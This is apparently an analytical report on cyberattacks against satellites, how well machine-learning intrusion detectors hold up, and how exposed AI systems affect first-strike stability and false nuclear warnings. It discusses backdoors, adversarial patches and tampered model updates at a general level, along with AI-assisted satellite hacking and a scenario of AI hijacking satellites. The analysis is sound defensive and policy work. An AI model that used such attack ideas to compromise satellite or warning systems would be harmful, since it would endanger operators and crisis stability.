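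Collecting claims from Telegram can overstate some attacks, because hackers exaggerate, and miss others, because companies keep quiet about attacks that no hacker claims. On 5 March 2026 a group called Mobir, which a security firm has linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed to have deleted over 500 terabytes of data from the Emirati satellite company Space42 and related firms. In *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (Via Satellite, 2026), Poirier writes that she first thought the claim was inflated. Two days later the group's publicity channel released a recording that showed someone deleting the company's files. A month later Mobir claimed to have disrupted the network of the Saudi operator Arabsat, but gave no details.

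Other counts give very different totals. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2025 Space Threat Assessment* lists roughly 117 publicly reported incidents from January to August 2025, or about 15 a month, while Poirier's total works out at 34 a month. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (Ear, 2025) analyses only 108 attacks from several decades, even though it includes jamming, spoofing and high-powered lasers.

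| Source | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Poirier | 2025 | 407 | Operations found in open sources |
| Kratos | January to August 2025 | About 117 | Publicly reported incidents |
| Ear | Several decades | 108 | Cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and lasers |

Older cases involve the spacecraft more directly, but the evidence is disputed. In 1998 the German-American satellite ROSAT turned its X-ray sensor towards the Sun, which ruined the sensor. A confirmed intrusion had occurred at the NASA centre that controlled the satellite, but Ear acknowledges that people still debate whether a cyberattack caused the malfunction. He nevertheless includes it among his 108 attacks, and because so many details are missing, he derives 432 possible sequences of steps for it. The case therefore provides little evidence about how satellites get hacked.

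A stronger case involves Terra, the NASA satellite whose data the Firefly experiment falsified. A US congressional commission reported in 2011 that in 2008 somebody had completed all the steps needed to command Terra but had sent no commands. If that account is right, the intruder came closer to controlling a satellite than anyone in the 2025 count.

The lack of attacks on satellites in recent counts is also weak evidence that satellites are safe. Bernstein (2026), in *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say*, cites Poirier as saying that the space segment is almost never named as the entry point, perhaps because satellites lack the means to detect an intruder. Office networks usually keep logs that investigators can examine, but many satellites send down little data that would reveal an intrusion.

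### The claim of a 400% surge

Bernstein's headline reports a 400% surge, meaning five times some earlier level, but does not give that level. Poirier's article, published in the same magazine six days earlier, suggests a decline. She found more than 67 cyber operations against the space sector during the 12-day war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, and at least 25 in the context of the Iran war between 28 February and 30 April 2026. The daily rate therefore fell from about 5.6 to 0.4.

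Both claims can be true if they measure different things. Poirier counts operations that someone announced or reported. A company that monitors its own network also sees failed attempts, most of them automated, and those can multiply within hours. The experts Bernstein quotes include Norm Laudermilch, head of security at the satellite-imaging company Vantor, which would have this kind of data.

Measuring over a short period can also exaggerate a surge. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2026 Space Threat Assessment* notes that the internet company Cloudflare saw attacks from Iran on Western countries rise to about seven times their normal level on 27 February. The figure covers a single day, the day before the American and Israeli strikes began, and is not specific to space companies.

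The 400% figure is therefore poor evidence that satellites were in greater danger. Poirier's view that attacks became fewer but more sophisticated is more useful, though she says she probably undercounted them. She found that attackers always got in through the ground segment or the company's IT systems, and that satellites in orbit did not seem to have been harmed. Physical force did more damage than these cyberattacks. On 9 March a Hezbollah missile destroyed ground stations in Israel belonging to the satellite operator SES, whose customers there were mostly civilian.

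### Whether anyone has attacked a learned model

The published accounts of these incidents don't mention anyone tampering with a learned model. The attack on Space42 is the most likely exception. Bayanat, which is now part of the company, uses machine learning to analyse satellite images, so the deleted files could have included training data or models. There is no public evidence that they did. Deleting a model is also a cruder attack than secretly changing its outputs.

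The absence of known cases is only moderate evidence that none occurred. Investigators normally report which computers intruders reached and what they stole or destroyed, and may have no reason to check whether a model's weights have changed. A company might also replace a badly performing model without suspecting an attack. Still, most attackers in the public record wanted publicity, money or secrets, and none of these requires altering a model. The attackers with the most to gain from altering one would be intelligence services preparing for a war, and they would try hard to avoid detection.

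### How AI changes the attacker's costs

AI makes it easier to learn how a satellite works. Andrzej Olchawa, a space-security engineer quoted in *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse* (Pultarova, 2026), says that understanding a spacecraft's commands and telemetry once meant studying thousands of pages of technical documents. A language model can now summarise those documents and write software to decode the data. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that the Russian hacking group Fancy Bear had used language models to research satellite communications and radar.

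When AI speeds up research and programming, the total work of an attack falls by a smaller proportion. Suppose reading documents and writing software make up 60% of the work, and AI reduces that part to a tenth. The total falls to 0.4 + 0.06 = 46% of the original. Even if AI eliminated that part, the other 40% would remain, including getting into the network and testing the attack on similar equipment. Those tasks are difficult with satellites because the hardware is often rare and a mistake may alert the operator. AI can help with them too, for example by writing convincing phishing messages, but it can't supply an unusual flight computer for testing.

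A language model probably saves attackers the most effort on small satellites that use open-source software and mass-produced parts, since they can study the same code and buy the same components. The saving also applies to every later target with the same parts. For a classified satellite with custom-built software, attackers have much less material to give the model.

Defenders get some of the same benefit, because they can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. But after finding a flaw in a satellite, the operator has to test a fix and upload it without losing the spacecraft, and some older satellites may not accept fixes at all. Flaws in satellites can therefore remain exploitable much longer than flaws in an office network, so finding satellite flaws faster probably helps attackers more than defenders.

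Poirier told Pultarova that there were no known AI-enabled cyberattacks on space systems. Nothing in later reports suggests that anyone has since used AI to seize a satellite. In November 2026, Journal du Net quoted the French security expert Antoine Hautin, who still considered a remote takeover of a satellite unlikely. But Poirier's statement is weaker evidence about attacks on the ground segment, because a phishing message written by a language model may leave no sign of how it was written. The first AI-assisted intrusion at a satellite company could easily have happened already without anyone being able to tell that AI was involved.

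Researchers at CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity centre, expect AI to be capable of a severely disruptive attack in orbit within as little as two years. In their scenario, AI hijacks satellites and steers them into others. The attacker would need control of a satellite that can manoeuvre, accurate tracking of the target, and enough time before the operator intervenes. CR14's staff know the subject well because the centre runs exercises in which teams attack and defend simulated satellites, but a successful attack in an exercise is weak evidence of how soon one could succeed against a real operator.

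### Detecting intruders with machine learning

An intrusion detector monitors a system for signs of an attack. A learned detector can in principle recognise unfamiliar attacks by their unusual effects, but a small satellite has little power to run one, and the satellite's normal behaviour changes as it ages.

Fayyaz and colleagues review a detector made for CubeSats, small satellites built from 10 cm cubes. It uses two neural networks to monitor messages between the spacecraft's components. One examines the timing of messages and the other examines their contents. The team reported results as F1 scores:

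F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attacks that the detector finds. The timing network scored 99.6% against floods of messages and 90.2% against subtly altered ones, and the contents network scored 87.7% against replayed messages. However, the training data came from drones, which may communicate quite differently from satellites. The team tested the detector on an engineering model and scheduled it for launch in the second half of 2024, but no public information confirms that it has run in orbit.

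Stein and colleagues tested whether a detector still works on a satellite that was not in its training data. They used recordings from a laboratory testbed with two satellite nodes, which combined real sensor readings and radio signals with simulated orbits. The detector had to classify each observation as normal or as one of six kinds of attack, such as jamming or replay. The table gives each model's average F1 score across the seven classes. Every model except the first received the eight most recent observations.

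| Model | Trained on satellite 1, tested on 2 | Trained on satellite 2, tested on 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote), one observation | 78.8% | 88.8% |
| Simple neural network | 61.2% | 14.7% |
| Network that first processes hardware, orbit and radio data separately | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Transformer, which also learns how observations relate over time | 76.5% | 90.1% |

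The design that worked best in one direction did not work best in the other, so an operator could not be sure in advance which to choose for a new satellite. The simple network's drop from 61.2% to 14.7% is a good reason to distrust any detector tested only on familiar spacecraft.

The high scores should also be treated with caution, because the network that processes the three kinds of data separately did better on a satellite it was not trained on than in the main test, where it scored 75.7% after training on data from both satellites. An unfamiliar satellite should be harder, so the two satellites are probably very alike, or the main test happened to contain more difficult attacks.

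The way researchers divide their data can also inflate scores. Stein and colleagues normally kept each attack's observations together in either the training set or the test set. When they split the observations at random instead, the score of a transformer that used one observation at a time rose from 82.1% to 92.3%, largely because the training set then included parts of the attacks used to test it.

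One of the six attacks was eavesdropping, and only listening to a radio signal doesn't change what the satellite measures. A detector that finds eavesdropping in the recordings has therefore probably learned something about how the testbed staged the attack.

All six attacks affect communications, and most of the detector's success came from radio measurements. The transformer scored 9.4% with only hardware data and 7.0% with only orbital data. The detector might miss an intruder who uses a valid account to send a well-formed command over a clear link, which is roughly what happened to Viasat's modems.

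Erwin (2025), in *The race to defend satellites from cyberattacks*, reports that the consulting firm Deloitte launched the first of nine planned satellites in March 2025 to demonstrate an onboard system for detecting intrusions. Data from real spacecraft would be a valuable addition to laboratory recordings, although Deloitte will probably have to stage most of the attacks itself.

An intruder can also alter a learned detector. The designers of the CubeSat detector planned to train it on the ground and improve it through regular firmware updates, so anyone who controlled the update channel could replace both the detector and the software it was meant to protect. An operator can reduce this risk with a simple rule enforced outside the update system, such as requiring two people at separate sites to approve every new model.

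## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

There is no publicly confirmed attack on a satellite system's machine learning model, but leaders could act on the fear of one long before it happened. If a country depends on satellites that an enemy might blind without warning, its leaders may decide in a crisis to attack while the satellites still work. Their decision would depend on how much they stand to lose by waiting and how likely they think an enemy attack is.

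### Three kinds of stability

Crisis stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to use force first. It depends partly on factors other than weapons, such as how badly each government wants the disputed territory and whether the leaders trust each other.

First-strike stability is the part of crisis stability that depends on the two sides' military forces. Glenn Kent and David Thaler, analysts at the RAND Corporation, developed the idea for nuclear weapons in the late 1980s. They define a situation as stable when neither leader thinks his rival is under pressure to strike first because of the state of the rival's forces. A leader whose own forces are safe may therefore still attack if he believes his rival's forces are so exposed that the rival will soon have to use them.

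Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, every missile carries ten warheads, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. Either country could destroy all the other's missiles with 20 of its own. If each missile carried one warhead, the attacker would need 200 missiles, twice as many as it has. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) cites the American plan to put fewer warheads on each land-based missile as a policy meant to weaken the incentive to strike first.

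Smaller arsenals are not necessarily safer. If two countries each halve their forces to fifty missiles but keep ten warheads on each missile, either side can destroy all fifty of the other's missiles with ten of its own. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) similarly concluded that cuts in American and Soviet weapons would do little for stability, and could reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they were deployed mattered more than the totals.

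Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to build more or newer weapons in response to the other. In *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, Gallagher and Sankaran use a broad idea of strategic stability that includes this incentive, wars of choice, unwanted wars and general political relations. They think the greatest danger from new space technology is how each country reacts to what it imagines the others might do.

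### Applying first-strike stability to space

In *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space*, Morgan (2010) applied Kent and Thaler's idea to satellites. He argued that stability was eroding because American forces depended heavily on satellites and more states were learning to interfere with them. A first strike in this sense is any attack, nuclear or not, on another country's space systems, including its ground stations and data networks.

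Morgan acknowledged that the comparison with nuclear war is weak because fear of annihilation restrains a leader considering a nuclear strike, while an attack on a satellite may kill nobody. He therefore wanted the United States to threaten punishment and also to make such attacks less useful to the attacker. He distinguished between types of satellite and between reversible and destructive attacks, because a state might jam a communications satellite early in a crisis but still hesitate to destroy one that watches for missile launches.

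Eric Sayers, who reviewed Morgan's book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thought it should have paid more attention to redundancy, including large constellations of small satellites. SpaceX's Starlink, one such constellation, has since kept Ukraine's forces connected with only brief interruptions, despite repeated Russian jamming and cyberattacks.

Four factors affect how tempting a satellite system is as a first target:

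- **Redundancy and resilience.** Losing a few satellites matters much more to the main American missile-warning system, which has about ten, than to a network of thousands.
- **The value of the system.** An attacker gains more by disabling a satellite on which a whole campaign depends than one that supplies extra pictures.
- **The available weapons.** Jamming can stop when the attacker chooses, but a missile leaves debris that can hit anyone's satellites, including the attacker's.
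- **Politics and dependence.** A state that relies heavily on its own satellites has more to lose from a war in space.

A mega-constellation, which has hundreds or thousands of satellites, reduces the incentive to strike first because an attacker would need an impractical number of missiles to disable it quickly. The effect should be strongest between two countries that both depend on space. A country with few satellites has less reason for restraint. If it can't disable a constellation one satellite at a time, it may become more interested in detonating a nuclear weapon in orbit, the only weapon that could plausibly disable most of the constellation at once.

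Machine learning mainly complicates the first factor. Thousands of satellites may be physically separate and still run the same model.

### A threshold for striking first

A leader in a crisis can strike now or wait and risk an attack. Suppose that peace is worth 0 to him, striking first is worth −40 and being struck first is worth −100. War is bad either way, but it's worse for the side that takes the first blow. If he puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting is worth on average

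−100 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = −100p

He does better by striking if −100p is lower than −40, which means that p is above 40%. More generally, the threshold is

p* = F/S

where F is the cost of striking first and S is the cost of being struck first.

| Situation | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| The state relies on fragile AI | 40 | 160 | 25% |
| The state has resilient systems | 40 | 60 | 67% |
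| The state has a secret way into the enemy's systems | 20 | 100 | 20% |

A state has more reason to attack when a weakness in its own systems raises S or a weakness in the enemy's systems lowers F. The motive is fear in the first case and opportunity in the second. Writers on cyber weapons often discuss both kinds of weakness as vulnerability, but leaders may respond to them quite differently.

One side's weakness can also endanger the other. Suppose each side puts the chance of an enemy attack at 30%. In the starting case, both wait. If one side comes to rely on fragile AI, its threshold for striking first drops to 25%, and it has a reason to strike. If the other side understands this, it should raise its own estimate of an attack, perhaps above its threshold of 40%. It then has a reason to strike too, even though its own satellites are as safe as before.

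The model's numbers are invented, and no government could measure the real ones. The model also gives the leader only two choices, when in practice he could disperse his forces, check with ground radar or call his opponent. These options often make waiting less dangerous. So the model can show whether a change raises or lowers the incentive to strike first, but it can't show how close any real crisis is to war.

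### From exposure to pre-emption

Pre-emption is an attack by a state that believes the other side is about to attack. The argument that exposed machine learning encourages it has five premises:

1. States rely on satellite systems that use learned models.
2. Attackers can impair those systems.
3. Leaders on both sides believe this.
4. An attacker's access is perishable, because operators fix flaws and retrain models.
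5. Acting early therefore beats waiting.

States clearly rely on satellites, but it is much less clear that they rely on the models. The best-documented military use is image analysis, and if a model that sorts images fails, analysts can go through the images themselves, with a delay of perhaps hours or days. In the table, reliance on AI raises the harm from being struck from 100 to 160, so the failure of the models would have to add 60% to the harm done by the rest of the attack. That seems implausible for a ship detector, but more plausible for software that tracks hundreds of missiles at once, because people couldn't take over the work in time.

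Reliance on satellites also varies between countries. In Ukraine, Russian forces have often used ground-based communications, ordinary artillery and missiles with targets programmed before launch. An army that fights like this loses less when its satellites fail, so it has less reason to strike first for fear of losing them.

The evidence that attackers can impair these systems is strongest for the ground network. Intruders disabled Viasat's modems around the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that a prepared attacker can time a cyberattack to suit a military plan. But Russia had already chosen to invade, so the attack is not evidence that vulnerable satellites cause wars. Painted patches would be much less dependable, and a backdoor would require access to the model or its training data well before the crisis.

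A state would need to face a far more serious threat than an attack that causes errors in an image model before it launched a pre-emptive nuclear strike. *TNSR*'s *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* warns that states might use non-nuclear technologies to paralyse an enemy's ability to retaliate, which could create incentives for pre-emption. To do this, an attacker would have to disrupt the enemy's warning sensors, communications or weapons, most of which would have back-ups.

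An attacker who finds a flaw in a satellite's machine learning system has good reason to hide it, because the operator will fix it if he learns of it. The operator's leaders can't feel pressure to strike first because of a flaw they don't know about. They might still have a general fear that their systems are compromised, and such fears needn't follow the evidence. Breaking Defense's *Fearing US hostility, Russia could escalate early in a space conflict* (2025) reports that RAND considered Russian fears of an American first strike in space inflated.

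General awareness of AI may not be enough to change what leaders do, however. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security faced a rival great power. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about the rival's use of AI and machine learning, and the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. The games can't rule out a small effect, and players might respond differently after several more years of progress in AI. But if exposure to AI created strong pressure to pre-empt, the games would probably have shown some sign of it.

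Attackers risk losing their access to a system before they use it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, who describe a cyber advantage as a brief window that a state may want to exploit with military forces before it closes. Breaking Defense's *Norms plus counterspace weapons RAND recommends holistic strategy to deter space attack* (2023) quotes a similar warning that physical anti-satellite weapons in orbit could create "use or lose" incentives.

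But how quickly an attacker loses access varies widely. SpaceX has responded to interference with Starlink by patching its software within hours, while some older satellites may not accept a fix at all. Retraining a model might spoil an adversarial pattern designed for its old weights but leave a backdoor intact.

An attacker also can't be sure that a flaw found earlier still works. If the operator has a 10% chance of closing a flaw each month, one last tested a year ago has only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of still being usable. Testing it again might reveal the intrusion. The risk of losing access is therefore a reason to use a flaw soon, but also a reason not to start a war that depends on it.

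The last premise is too strong, because a state may have reason to use a flaw without having reason to start a war. Blinding some satellites for six hours has little military value unless the attacker's forces are ready to take advantage of it. The pressure to act early should therefore be much stronger after both sides have mobilised than in peacetime, when an intelligence service would usually rather preserve its access and keep collecting secrets.

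McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas complain in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners often assume an advantage in moving first without saying what they mean by it. CNA (2025), an American defence research organisation, claims that even a temporary advantage in space could create decisive opportunities in the fighting elsewhere. It adds that large constellations in low Earth orbit could reduce this advantage because they have more satellites than they need.

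The argument as a whole is fairly weak for most current uses of machine learning. It is stronger for a state that has automated a task people cannot take over and that faces an enemy whose forces are already in position.

### Shared flaws and the safety of numbers

Suppose a constellation has 100 satellites and an attack disables each one with probability 0.1. If the satellites fail independently, the attacker disables about 10. The chance of losing more than 20 is less than one in a thousand, and the chance of losing all of them is 0.1¹⁰⁰.

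Now suppose that all 100 satellites run the same model and that an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that disables it. The average loss is still 10 satellites, but the attacker now has a 90% chance of disabling none and a 10% chance of disabling all of them. A leader deciding whether to start a war may be more tempted by a one-in-ten chance of blinding the enemy completely than by the near-certainty of disabling a tenth of a constellation that can spare them.

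An obvious remedy is to put different models on different satellites. If half use one model and half another, with a separate 10% chance of a flaw in each, the chance of losing the whole constellation falls to 1%. But the chance of losing at least half of it rises to 19%:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

Whether a second model helps depends on how many satellites the mission needs. The chance of failure falls from 10% to 1% if 40 are enough, but rises to 19% if the mission needs 60. Using two models therefore works well only for a constellation with plenty of spare capacity, and the second model also costs money to build and test.

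Only some attacks on a shared model would disable all the satellites at once. A harmful update or a trigger sent over a common radio link could affect the entire constellation. A painted pattern affects only satellites that photograph it. It might hide a missile launcher from every satellite that passes overhead, which could be all the attacker wants, but it wouldn't stop those satellites from finding other launchers.

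Schneider (2026) similarly argues that a highly centralised node makes a nuclear command network efficient but can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, because so much depends on it. Copies of a shared model may run on thousands of separate computers, so the model isn't a node in the usual sense. It could still have the same effect if one flaw disabled every copy.

A shared flaw might also change which weapons an attacker prefers. If a nuclear explosion is otherwise the only way to disable a mega-constellation, a software attack would be a less destructive alternative. That would make the constellation more tempting to attack, but the attack might do far less permanent harm.

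### Why uncertain effects may restrain an attacker

A common objection to the argument for pre-emption is that cyber effects are too uncertain for a first strike. The threshold model assumed that striking first always worked. Suppose instead that it works with probability q, and that a state whose attack fails suffers as much as if the enemy had struck first. The threshold becomes

p* = [qF + (1 − q)S]/S

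For the state that relies on fragile AI, F is 40 and S is 160. If its attack is certain to work, the threshold is 25%, as before. If the attack has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 62.5%, well above the 40% in the starting case.

A weakness in a state's satellites may affect its own attack as well as its defence. Leaders who suspect that an enemy has compromised their satellites can't be sure that their missiles will have accurate targets or that their orders will get through. This can make them afraid to wait, but it can also make a first strike look hopeless.

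However, uncertainty restrains only leaders who recognise it. If the real chance of success is 50% but a leader believes it's 90%, he will strike if he thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 32.5%, when the threshold should be 62.5%. If his estimate falls between those figures, he will strike by mistake.

*Gaming Space* (Morgan, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for comparing possible attacks and defences. Each side moves in turn, and analysts score every option on its effectiveness, whether it will be available by a given date, how likely it is to escalate the conflict and how much political damage it would do. When an option is very effective but carries a high risk of escalation or would do serious political damage, the method is to look for a better one. A secret attack on a learned model might score well on the last two criteria, but its effectiveness would be hard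 to score without the actual model to test it on.

### What 115 teams did in a simulated nuclear crisis

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* provides the best experimental evidence on whether fear or opportunity is more dangerous. Schneider and her colleagues ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and takes over the region. In the second, it invades the players' country and prepares its nuclear forces.

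The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit that could cut the neighbour off from its own nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, which the researchers called a vulnerability. A third group had both, and the fourth had neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were nearly identical. In both, the attack would probably work, but nobody knew how long its effects would last.

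The study uses James Acton's narrow definition of crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first. If fear of vulnerability were the main danger, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the quickest to use nuclear weapons.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
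| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second. Every team that used them had an exploit. If the four groups were about the same size, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and chance alone would put all nine in the two exploit groups less than once in 500 times. The difference between the two exploit groups is much less reliable, since it amounts to about three teams.

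The vulnerability seems to have made players cautious. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second believed it encouraged nuclear restraint. Some doubted their own weapons would work. This fits the revised threshold model, in which the prospect of a failed attack can outweigh the fear of waiting.

Players with an exploit were far more confident in it than its description justified. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

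Many teams used the exploit as part of a counterforce campaign, an attempt to disable the enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them. Of the 43 teams that described such a campaign in the second scenario, 20 planned to rely on the cyberattack, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to do without it.

The vulnerability led some teams to delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to lower commanders or automatic systems, which is dangerous but is not the effect that the argument for pre-emption predicts. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or after a successful cyberattack on its nuclear command system. Such an order makes retaliation harder for an enemy to prevent, but it also means that a software fault or false alarm could start a nuclear war.

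A state that feared losing contact with its satellites might make a similar choice and let their onboard software act alone.

The researchers deliberately made the exploit unusually powerful, so that if it had no effect, they could be fairly sure weaker ones wouldn't either. Because it did have an effect, the result may overstate what a realistic exploit would do. The teams faced no live opponent, 71% of the players were American, and only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts. The exploit targeted nuclear command, not satellites or learned models. The study is good evidence that people respond differently to their own side's weakness than to an enemy's, but only indirect evidence about attacks on AI in space.

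### Whether reversible attacks replace destructive ones

A second objection to the argument for pre-emption is that cyberattacks and jamming could make a crisis less violent. A state that can blind a satellite for a few hours may not need to destroy it. Blinding it leaves no debris, and the satellite may work normally afterwards.

The wargame partly supports this objection. Many players thought the exploit was less escalatory than other attacks, partly because they expected it to stay covert, and chose it for that reason. But the counterforce plans split almost evenly between those that relied on the cyberattack and those that combined it with other means. In the second group, disabling the enemy's nuclear command looked like an opening for an attack rather than a substitute for one.

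A government whose satellites have been blinded, even reversibly, can't tell from that alone whether the attacker wants to send a message or hide an approaching missile. Reversible attacks may therefore reduce the risk of destruction in orbit but not the risk of war on the ground, and leaders who consider them safe will probably use them more often.

### Golden Dome

The United States is developing Golden Dome, a missile shield made up of sensors and interceptors, many of them in orbit. President Trump announced the programme in 2025, and its proposed cost is $178 billion. The United States may never complete it in full, but if it does, the shield will effectively be a mega-constellation central to nuclear defence.

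A shield can weaken first-strike stability even if it works only moderately well. Suppose a rival has 1,000 nuclear warheads and the shield can stop 100. If the rival launches them all, 900 get through. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 900 of them, the shield could stop all the remaining 100. The shield is therefore far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits, and the rival's leaders can do the same calculation.

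Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, reached much the same conclusion about earlier American and Soviet plans. They found that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. A smaller defence against accidental launches or other countries' missiles might not, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed to go beyond that.

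Golden Dome may already be affecting arms-race stability, because a rival can start building more missiles or anti-satellite weapons before it knows whether the shield works. Both take years to develop, so a government that waited to find out could fall behind.

The Golden Dome shield could also plausibly rely on learned models for work that people could not easily take over, because it would have to combine data from many satellites and assign interceptors within minutes. It isn't clear from public information how much of the system would depend on such models, and engineers could use fixed rules for some of the work.

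If all the sensors shared one tracking model, a rival would have a strong reason to look for a flaw in it. The rival would need to exploit the flaw at the start of a war, because missile defenses that failed a day later might already have stopped its missiles. American leaders who knew this would have more reason to fear waiting in a crisis.

A fragile shield could also have the opposite effect. A rival confident that it could defeat the shield would have less reason to fear an American first strike, so it might feel less pressure to attack. But proving this ability to the Americans would reveal the flaw, which they would then fix. If the rival kept the flaw secret, the Americans might keep believing that the shield would protect them and take risks in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.

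## False warnings and doubtful data

Two governments can also go to war when neither wants to strike first, because one misreads what has happened. A leader who believes a false report of incoming missiles thinks the enemy has already attacked, so he no longer has a reason to wait.

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) distinguishes accidental escalation, which results from a mistaken or unauthorised action, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not expect its action to lead to escalation. A false warning could lead to either. If a state retaliated for a missile attack that never happened, the escalation would be accidental. If it sent bombers into the air as a precaution and its rival took this for the start of an attack and fired, the escalation would be inadvertent.

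A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Leaders can also blame an enemy for sabotage when a satellite has failed because of a worn-out part or a solar storm.

### How far to believe a warning

Suppose that the chance of a missile attack on a given day is 0.1%. A satellite detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. If p is the chance of an attack before the warning, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a warning is true is

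dp / [dp + f(1 − p)] = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.000999) ≈ 50%

When attacks are rare, about half of a satellite's warnings can be false even if it seldom makes errors. For example, if attacks occurred on 1,000 days out of a million, a satellite that detected 99% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days would give 990 correct warnings and 999 false ones.

If spoofing raises the false-alarm rate to 1%, the satellite produces 9,990 false alarms for the same 990 true ones, and the chance that a warning is true falls to 9%. That chance also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand.

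| Chance of attack before the warning | After a warning, 0.1% false alarms | After a warning, 1% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% |

Leaders should doubt a warning from even a good sensor in calm times, but in a severe crisis they would have reason to believe a warning from a sensor they know an enemy can spoof. A false warning is therefore most dangerous when tension is already high, which is also when an enemy has the most reason to interfere with satellites.

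A second sensor can help a great deal. The next table adds a radar that is as good as the satellite and assumes a 0.1% chance of attack beforehand. In the last row, spoofing raises each sensor's false-alarm rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the extra false alarms occur on the same days for both sensors.

| What the sensors report | Chance of attack |
|---|---:|
| Satellite warns, no radar available | 50% |
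| Satellite and radar both warn, with independent errors | 99.9% |
| Satellite warns, radar shows nothing | 1% |
| Both warn, but an enemy can spoof the satellite | 99% |
| Both warn, but one deception can fool both | 10% |

Adding a radar that the spoofer can't reach undoes almost all the damage, raising the chance from 9% to 99%, while adding one that can also be spoofed by the same deception raises it by about one percentage point.

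### Ignoring a true warning

Leaders' belief that spoofing is common is enough to cause the fall from 50% to 9%, even if no spoofing occurs. Suppose a government disperses its bombers whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above 25%. It would act on a warning from a satellite it trusted but ignore the same warning from one it suspected, even if that warning was correct.

An enemy planning a surprise attack might therefore cause several false alarms first. This could easily backfire, because each alarm might put the victim's forces on alert and lead engineers to the flaw. In *Stellar Deception*, Reese and Nemr use hypothetical examples to make a related argument about emergencies in orbit. They think the mere possibility of false data could make controllers hesitate, so an attacker might achieve much of the effect of falsifying data just by threatening to do it.

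Doubt about satellite data also makes the absence of a warning less reassuring. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% before leaders check the satellite data. If the satellite detects 99% of attacks, the absence of a warning lowers that chance to 0.1%. If leaders think the enemy could hide half its attacks from the satellite, it lowers the chance only to about 5%, and they might keep their forces on alert even without a warning.

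### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where officers checked such reports before forwarding them. Chatham House describes the period as extremely tense.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes the false alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was nearly 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Its designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox the Sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds could reflect sunlight into the infrared sensor. The system reported more launches as different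 clouds caught the light.

Forden and colleagues call the reflection explanation a plausible guess. The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a geostationary satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, as engineers would do if reflections were the problem.

Petrov took no action. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellite system, which the Soviet Union had brought into service only that year, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

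In the Petrov incident, the sensor failed on an input that its designers hadn't foreseen, much as a cloud detector fails on images unlike its training data. There was no attacker and, as far as anyone knows, no learned model. An enemy who understood the weakness might have tried to cause the same error, but would also have needed to imitate a much larger attack to convince Petrov.

It's hard to say how close the incident came to war. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, so Petrov may not have been the only person who could have stopped them. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

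### The faulty computer at NORAD

US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Defense Secretary to President Carter, describes three false warnings in two weeks. All came from one minicomputer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The longest, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour:

1. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed incoming missiles. The count quickly reached 200.
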